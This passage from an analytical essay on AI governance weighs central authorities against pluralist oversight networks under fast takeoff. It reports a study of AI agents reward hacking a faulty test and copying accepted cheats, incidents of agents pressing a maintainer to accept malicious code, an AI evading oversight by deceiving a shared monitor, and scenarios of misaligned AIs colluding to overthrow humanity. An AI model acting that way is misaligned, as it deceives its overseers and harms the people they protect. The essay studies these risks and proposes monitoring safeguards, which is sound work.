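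With more than two reviewers, a group can set a rule between requiring one approval and requiring all of them. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees, which act when enough members agree, and worked out their best size and level of consensus. The right number of votes depends on how good the members are, so AI could also speed up a pluralist network by improving members' judgment enough that fewer votes are needed.

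In a network of 20 independent members, a rule that lets any one member halt a model would be very fast but nearly useless. Even with AI, each member has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the network would halt 64% of harmless models. If the network instead required ten votes, unaided members with the original error rates would halt about 0.3% of harmless models and more than 99.9% of dangerous ones. With AI, they would need only five votes to keep mistaken halts that rare, and they would still halt practically every dangerous model.

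In the earlier example of a 20-member network, in which each member takes 60 days on average to act, five members have acted about 17 days after the alarm and ten about 40 days after it. If five votes were enough instead of ten, the network could respond in less than half the time without any member working faster. The members would have to be willing to change the rule, though, and those who are used to having a veto may not be.

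Engineers have a more extreme version of this result. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) describes Edward Moore and Claude Shannon's theorem that enough unreliable components, suitably arranged, can make a completely reliable system. Sah objected that complete reliability takes infinitely many components, which to an economist means an infinite cost. AI weakens this objection, because another thousand reviews by a language model cost very little, and nobody needs complete reliability anyway. But the theorem applies only if the components fail independently, which a thousand copies of one model probably don't.

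### When everyone makes the same mistake

Correlated error is a mistake that several decision-makers make together because they rely on the same source or model. If both reviewers err together in this way, the second opinion adds nothing, and they halt 95% of real dangers and 5% of harmless models whichever rule they follow.

These are still good figures. Two unaided reviewers who both had to agree would halt only 64% of real dangers, and if either could halt a model alone, they would also stop 36% of harmless ones. An institution that compares itself with its own past could therefore be quite satisfied with a shared model. But it could no longer improve its decisions by adding people, because twenty members who share one model all miss the same 5% of dangers under any voting rule.

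Sharing a model in only some cases still does much of the same harm. Suppose the 20 members judge independently in half of all cases and repeat one model's answer in the other half. The chance that all of them miss a real danger is then about 2.5%, and it would stay there with 200 members. The 5% of dangers that the model misses could also include the worst ones, because an AI system trying to hide its behaviour has to deceive only that model to get past the whole network.

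This problem affects central authorities as well. A ministry with three layers of review has three chances to catch an error only if the layers judge separately. If every layer asks the same assistant for a summary, the three reviews amount to only one independent check. A pluralist network is somewhat better protected because nobody can order all its members to buy the same product, though they may all choose it because it's the best.

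In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that misbehaviour might be dangerously correlated across copies of a model. Anderson also argues that individually safe agents often don't make a safe group. The incidents behind this warning include the Hugging Face attack and one in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

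### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Reviewers can also become correlated by watching one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or stop and report the faulty test.

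In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each automatically labeled as accepted or not. Of the agents who saw a cheating program that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it, even though nearly every cheat was marked as rejected. Some agents also continued cheating on new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record.

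Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Similar dependence between two reviewers would make them much more likely to err together. If each errs 5% of the time independently, both err in one case out of 400. If the second errs 44% of the time after seeing the first err, both err in about one case out of 45.

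A quick approval that turns out to be wrong can do damage that a later correction doesn't repair, at least among these agents. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning appeared after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% did. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had overturned the decision reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends holding back the label until the work has passed hidden tests, which slows the decision in order to improve it.

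These figures are weak evidence about error rates in courts or newspapers. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The agents were also breaking a rule they had read, which is different from misjudging whether a model is dangerous. They were all trying to pass the same test, and they could see from the cheat how to do it. A journalist gains nothing by copying a regulator's mistake and might be rewarded for exposing it. The comparison is closer for AI agents that share a case file inside a ministry, or evaluators who read one another's reports before forming a view. They could write down their own judgement first, which adds almost no time if they work in parallel.

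The models also differed a lot. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so a team with several kinds of model might contain at least one that reports a faulty test. It is harder to choose the right model beforehand. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The cheating also didn't always persist, since all 3,055 agents in the networks of 256 followed the rule on their second problem.

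### Officials who delay or refuse

Government staff, like the caseworker mentioned earlier, can each judge an order for themselves and refuse it. Jordan Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025) calls this existing check an "implicit guardrail". Employees can also tell the public about an unethical task, and most soldiers wouldn't fire on civilians even under a direct order. An institution that has automated all its work has no staff to refuse orders or alert the public.

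Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar argument in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. If a president ordered mass surveillance of doubtful legality, officials would probably question the order and carry it out slowly. Leaders depend on hundreds or thousands of such officials. But a developer could build AI for "complete obedience", and a leader with enough of it would no longer need the officials.

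The officials who slow a government's orders down can therefore also stop the bad ones, and replacing those officials with software speeds up good and bad orders alike. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or going to a newspaper. The chance that at least one does so is 88%. That chance falls to 41% if software takes over 15 of the jobs, and to zero if it takes over all 20.

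The quality of decisions then depends heavily on who is in charge. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralized system, partly because a very capable person at the top has a large effect on who else gets appointed. Their model is about appointments, but an obedient AI workforce would presumably increase variation in a similar way, because every office would carry out the leader's decisions undiluted, whether they were good or bad.

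Some people see the loss of resistance as the goal. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell argues that the thinking behind DOGE assumes a bureaucracy should answer mainly, or even only, to the people at the top. On this view, AI overcomes both ordinary inertia and opposition from the "deep state". Farrell observes that whatever helps an American president remove obstructive officials would also help the Chinese Communist Party build software that carries out its programme perfectly.

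A serious objection is that officials who can block an unlawful order can also block a lawful reform that voters chose. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls such officials "faceless and similarly unaccountable". Its author blames incentives, because delegation let Congress avoid hard questions and gave agencies budgets and job security. The author also mentions a friend who welcomes abrupt change because he or she thinks slow and steady reform of government doesn't work. Arithmetic gives the objection some support. If each of the 20 officials has only a 2% chance of obstructing a lawful reform, there is a 33% chance that at least one will.

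Farrell describes another group of reformers who want faster government without making staff more obedient. They would give officials more freedom to do what is obviously right, and would revise the measures and even the goals based on what officials learn on the job. That might remove a lot of delay while keeping officials who can refuse. But it does little for an elected leader whose officials are slow because they dislike the policy.

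AI could in principle block unlawful orders without slowing lawful ones as much as human officials do. Davidson says that if governments replace officials with AI, those systems must not obey every instruction. Suppose one model does all 20 officials' jobs and refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 2% of lawful ones. An unlawful order then gets through 10% of the time, compared with 12% for the officials, and the model obstructs 2% of lawful reforms, compared with 33% for the officials.

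These figures hold only if the leader asks once and accepts the answer. A leader who could reword an unlawful order ten times, with a fresh 10% chance each time, would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty officials, by contrast, would remember the earlier attempts. Vaid's agents had clear instructions not to cheat, but most ignored them once they saw that cheating had been accepted. A rule against unlawful orders might weaken in the same way after one agent had carried out such an order.

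A leader might also have the model retrained, which would change all 20 jobs at once. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to have their own AI to watch for such abuse. Another safeguard would require a court's consent before anyone changes what the system refuses to do. That would bring back a veto point, but it would delay only changes to the system, and lawful orders could still go through the same day.

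## What this does to the case for central control under fast takeoff

A court that has to approve changes to the government's AI is one more veto point, and people who want a single authority over advanced AI doubt that there will be time for many of those. Their argument, the centralization case, has four premises:

1. A fast takeoff leaves only a short window for stopping a dangerous AI system.
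2. Dispersed checks would miss the window.
3. A central authority would act within it.
4. Acting in time is worth the added risk of error and abuse of power.

In a blog post, CWPS (2025) applies this argument to the whole world. It expects weapons that favour attackers and wants a global mechanism for governing technology that is "both binding and efficient". It warns that without one, "restraint becomes self-defeating", presumably because those who hold back can't rely on others to do the same.

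The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, by Felix, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Felix expects the American and Chinese governments to take over the first laboratories that can build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The two governments could then "make sure other people don't have weapons in the first place". This argument depends less on the central authority responding quickly to each new problem, because the authority would already control who gets the technology.

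Someone can accept half of the argument without wanting central control. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro lists as one threat AI progress so fast that it "challenges the response time of human oversight and governance". That is the first premise and much of the second, but neither premise determines who should be in charge.

AI decision tools mainly affect the second and third premises, because they speed up both central authorities and pluralist networks. The tools don't lengthen the window, and the models behind them may shorten it by speeding up AI research. The tools' effect on the fourth premise is mixed, because better analysis reduces errors, but software that follows orders can replace the officials who might refuse an unlawful one.

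The second and third premises are also hard to reconcile. A shorter window makes it more likely that dispersed checks will act too late, but also that a central authority will.

### Four windows

In the invented examples used so far, AI cuts the central authority's response time from 100 days to 55. It cuts the 20-member network's from 81 days to 40 if 15 members have to act, and from 218 to 109 if all 20 do. Here is who responds in time for four different windows.

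| Window | In time without AI | In time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Central authority; network needing 15 members | All three |
| 75 days | None | Central authority; network needing 15 members |
| 50 days | None | Network needing 15 members |
| 20 days | None | None |

With a 180-day deadline and no AI, speed is a good reason to prefer the central authority to a network that needs unanimity. AI removes that reason because every group then meets the deadline. With 75 days, both are late without AI, but with AI the central authority meets the deadline and the unanimous network still doesn't. With 50 days, only the network that needs 15 members meets it. With 20 days, putting one body in charge would achieve nothing by itself.

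The network's times in the table are averages, so it will sometimes be faster or slower. Under the earlier assumptions, there is about an 80% chance that 15 members would act within 50 days and a 17% chance that all 20 would act within 75 days.

Whether AI makes the choice between the central authority and unanimity matter less depends on how likely windows of different lengths are. Before AI, only the central authority was in time for windows between 100 and 218 days, and with AI that range is 55 to 109 days. If every length from one day to a year is equally likely, the chance that the window falls in this range drops from 32% to 15%. If instead every doubling is equally likely, so that a window of one to two weeks is as likely as one of six months to a year, the chance hardly changes, from 13% to 12%, and there is a 68% chance that the window is too short for either of them, even with AI.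 Anyone who takes a fast takeoff seriously should probably be closer to the second view.

Faster events can also shorten the time available to respond. If a problem now leaves 180 days, the unanimous network with AI would be late once events moved about 1.7 times as fast. The central authority would be late at 3.3 times the current speed, and the 15-member network at 4.5 times.

Some proposals for central control also have veto points. Kokotajlo wants international coordination over artificial general intelligence, and says this would be a hegemon only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a student of political science, replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. If five governments all had to agree, and each took as long as a member of the example network does with AI, they would need about 70 days, which is slower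 than the central authority in the example and much slower than the 15-member network.

### How fast AI is improving

The first premise is partly a forecast, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

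AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which takes its figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If those changes took as long as before, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.14 times, however quickly AI did the rest. That limit is too low, since a programmer who only gives guidance probably finishes sooner, but it shows how AI can write most of the code without making progress much faster.

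DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so AI could be doing a lot of the work and only keeping progress at its old rate. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but this is weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

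Other people in the industry disagree about how close full self-improvement is. Bao (2026), in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that at an August conference DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said current technology was far from models that redesign themselves independently, while Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected such models in 2027 or 2028. Sekhon also called self-improvement the core investment logic behind the industry's spending, so these companies have a financial reason to say it's coming. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that progress had clearly sped up since the summer, partly because AI was taking a larger part in AI research. Amodei was calling for a slowdown, though critics quoted in the article suspect that large companies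 want regulation that would hold back smaller rivals.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This is better evidence because it comes from outsiders with access to the company. If the window shrank in proportion, from 180 days to 90, the central authority and the 15-member network would still be in time, but the unanimous network would not.

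Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that capability won't set the pace of AI's effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence. But they think people and organisations will take time to change, and they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

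If they are right, many of the windows that matter are long enough for either form of government to respond. In that sense, their view weakens the first premise more than any of the company figures do. However, slow change in the economy doesn't guarantee a long window for every accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face finished within five days, while most organisations were still learning to use such systems.

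All this suggests that progress is speeding up in some places. It falls well short of a fast takeoff, though it doesn't rule one out for 2027 or 2028. AI 2027 describes somewhat faster progress than even its own team expected, as Kokotajlo acknowledged in 2025.

### Whether shared defences could keep up

Dispersed actors don't need to respond quickly if their defences are already in place. Buterin and AI 2027 disagree about whether they would be. In the scenario's worst ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences about where they are, even though it has cancer cured by 2029.

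His reply includes a rough calculation for airborne diseases. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection within hours by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so that number would fall to 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. But this result depends on all three measures working. Without the rapid tests, the total reduction is only a factor of 6, each case leads to 2.5 more, and the disease keeps spreading.

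Buterin thinks a good chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war cleanly.

He is also optimistic about software security. A superintelligent bug-finder would be very dangerous if only attackers had it, but if developers have it too, they can find the bugs before they release the code. That may be right for new code in the long run, but so far people have found flaws in existing software much faster than they have fixed them, as the Glasswing backlog shows. He would counter persuasion by giving each person an AI adviser only slightly weaker than the AI trying to manipulate them.

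Kokotajlo answers that nobody would be able to build these things. He imagines the leading companies buying, merging with or crushing their competitors during 2028. New technologies would arrive quickly, but nearly all of them would come from AI systems working toward the same misaligned goals. Those systems could fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop them.

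Much of the dispute depends on how far ahead the leader gets. Kokotajlo thinks trustworthy AI systems probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead, and he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

Davidson replies that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so a six-month lead isn't much. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to build what it needs for a takeover. A defender who starts six months later and builds at the same speed will be three-quarters finished when the attack comes. If the leader needs only three months, the defender won't even have started. Davidson's point therefore applies well to filters and robot factories but much less to hacking, where an attacker needs little new equipment.

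A second disagreement is about what happens if there are several superintelligent AI systems and none of them is trustworthy. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the spoils. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't instead betray the others to humans, who can offer it a deal backed by courts that humans intend to keep using. Finnveden favours offering such deals but thinks people probably wouldn't promise enough, even if a large enough promise would prevent a takeover.

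Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, also doubts that defensive AI always keeps up. He asks where the AI is that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why nobody built it beforehand. A defence can be feasible and still not exist when people need it, because nobody was paid to make it.

Kokotajlo's concerns about lead times are serious, but they don't clearly favour central control. If one project absorbs its rivals, no second-strongest AI is left to build defences with. Centralizing would help make the second premise true, because defence fails most easily when one developer is far ahead. Kokotajlo himself shares Buterin's worry about assuming that one dominant, well-behaved AI is the only way forward.

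### When attacking is cheap

Felix argues that shared defences can't work even if the gap between developers is small, because attackers choose where to strike. Someone planning a pandemic can release two pathogens at once, which costs much less than preparing for several pandemics. Missile defence has a similar problem, since an attacker can build more missiles or put the bomb in a shipping container. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise warns that the spread of AI hackers and virologists would "lower barriers for rogue actors to cause catastrophe".

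If defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each of ten kinds of attack, an attacker who tries all ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. If AI raised the defenders' chance to 99%, the attacker's chance would fall to about 10%, which is still high if a single success could end civilisation.

But a central authority that tries to stop others from having the technology has the same problem. If 50 groups secretly try to build forbidden systems and it catches each with 99% probability, there is again about a 40% chance that it misses at least one. Felix expects training costs to keep falling, which would let more groups try, and concedes that enforcement gets more invasive and less effective as the technology spreads. So control over access probably needs to be backed up by defences, which would work better if that control reduced the number of attackers.

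A commenter on the post argues that small groups could never defeat the strongest powers, because bioweapons are slow and drone swarms can stop other drone swarms. This objection seems beside the point, since a pathogen could kill millions of people without defeating any army.

The commenter's other objection is stronger. Felix had suggested that concentrated power might turn out fairly well, because AI would create so much wealth that even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a good life. The commenter replied that people also have an urge to dominate others, and that ordinary people won political power only once they could threaten their rulers with firearms. Felix rejected the historical claim, pointing out that China had gunpowder in the ninth century and stayed a monarchy for another thousand years. But Felix admitted to having given too little weight to rulers who want actively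 bad outcomes. That concession matters for the fourth premise, because the authority Felix describes would leave nobody able to resist such a ruler.

Controlling access doesn't require a single developer, either. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar said she was wary of putting all AI development into one institution and preferred something like Intelsat, the international body set up to run communications satellites. An international organisation would set the terms and hire several competing developers. That would keep a second-strongest AI in existence, as Buterin wants, while controlling who gets the most dangerous abilities. It would do little about a capable country that refused to join.

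### Triggers agreed in advance

With a 20-day window, the best hope is to make some decisions before the problem starts. A pre-authorised trigger does this by setting the response to a specific event, such as the theft of a model's weights. OpenAI's plan to pause an activity if staff can't rule out a false alarm within half an hour is a small example.

In the central authority's case, a trigger removes the time for drafting and approval. Detection, analysis and execution remain.

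| Type of order | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written and approved during the emergency | 100 | 55 |
| Written and approved beforehand | 40 | 13 |

The trigger without any AI is faster than AI without the trigger. Only the two together fit into 20 days.

The network gains even more. If all 20 members have promised to act on the alarm, and each needs an average of three days to do so, the last one finishes about 12 days after the problem starts, slightly faster than the central authority. Deciding in advance makes it matter much less whether one body or twenty would otherwise have had to decide.

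Triggers cover only the dangers somebody thought of, and a developer or AI system that knows the threshold can stay just below it. They also replace a considered judgement with a quick one, so there will be more mistakes. A sensible limit is to make the automatic step temporary and easy to undo, for example by having a halt end unless somebody confirms it.

The halt has to last long enough for the central authority to finish the slow steps. In the example, it still needs 2 days to draft an ordinary order and 40 to get it approved, so a two-week halt would end four weeks too early, while a six-week halt would be enough. If nine out of ten triggers turned out to be false alarms, there would be up to 54 weeks of needless halts, spread over nine models, for each real danger stopped. That is a long delay, but far less than nine halts with no end date could cause.

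A time limit on emergency powers does little to restrain an executive who can extend it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. The power to confirm a halt should therefore belong to a court or legislature.

### AI inspectors for Congress

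A legislature can restrain a fast executive only if it can see what the executive is doing. Hadshar notes that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may not work at AI speeds. She proposes ensuring that legislators, judges and investigative journalists also have access to the best AI.

*Rapid fire governance*, a chapter of Fisher's *Liberty by Design*, turns this idea into a fairly detailed plan. Since 1978, inspectors general inside US agencies have reported illegal activity to Congress, but the executive hires and manages them. Fisher would add AI inspectors that both branches have vetted. They would read, minute by minute, everything the executive's AI agents receive, produce and reason through. By law, Congress would have as much total computing power as the executive.

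If the inspectors found unconstitutional behaviour, Congress could suspend payments for the executive's computing. Fisher insists that this power must work quickly, because "a month of delay might be the equivalent of years of democratic subversion".

The inspectors could plausibly be that fast, but Congress would probably be slower. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't override an executive decision by its own vote. It has to pass a bill, which the president can veto. A president whose AI was breaking the law would presumably veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

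One way around this would be to fund the executive's computing for only 30 days at a time, so that payments would stop unless Congress renewed them. But a deadlock in Congress could also stop the payments when no one intended it. American budget disputes have already closed parts of the government for weeks, and a similar one could shut down the systems handling an emergency. It would be safer to have the inspectors' findings trigger a suspension of only the agents involved, for a few days, while a court looked at the evidence.

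Stopping payments might not stop the computers either, because the executive could use data centres it owns, or a supplier could keep running the systems on credit. The law would have to require suppliers to cut off access, and someone would need a way to check that they had.

False alarms would also be a problem at this scale. If the executive's agents took a million actions a day and the inspectors wrongly flagged one in 10,000, they would raise 100 false alarms a day. Another problem would arise if the inspectors' errors were correlated with those of the agents they watch. To address this, Fisher proposes having several independently built AI systems audit one another, so that the audit would fail only if all of them failed at once.

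The plan should still strengthen the fourth premise of the centralization case more than most safeguards would, since lawful orders could go ahead without an inspector's approval. But it can't be set up during a crisis. Fisher argues that people can trust the first inspectors only if humans are still doing enough of AI development to notice and report tampering. Later systems would then inherit that trust from the earlier ones that audited them. If AI takes over its own development before the first audit, no one will have good reason to believe any inspector.
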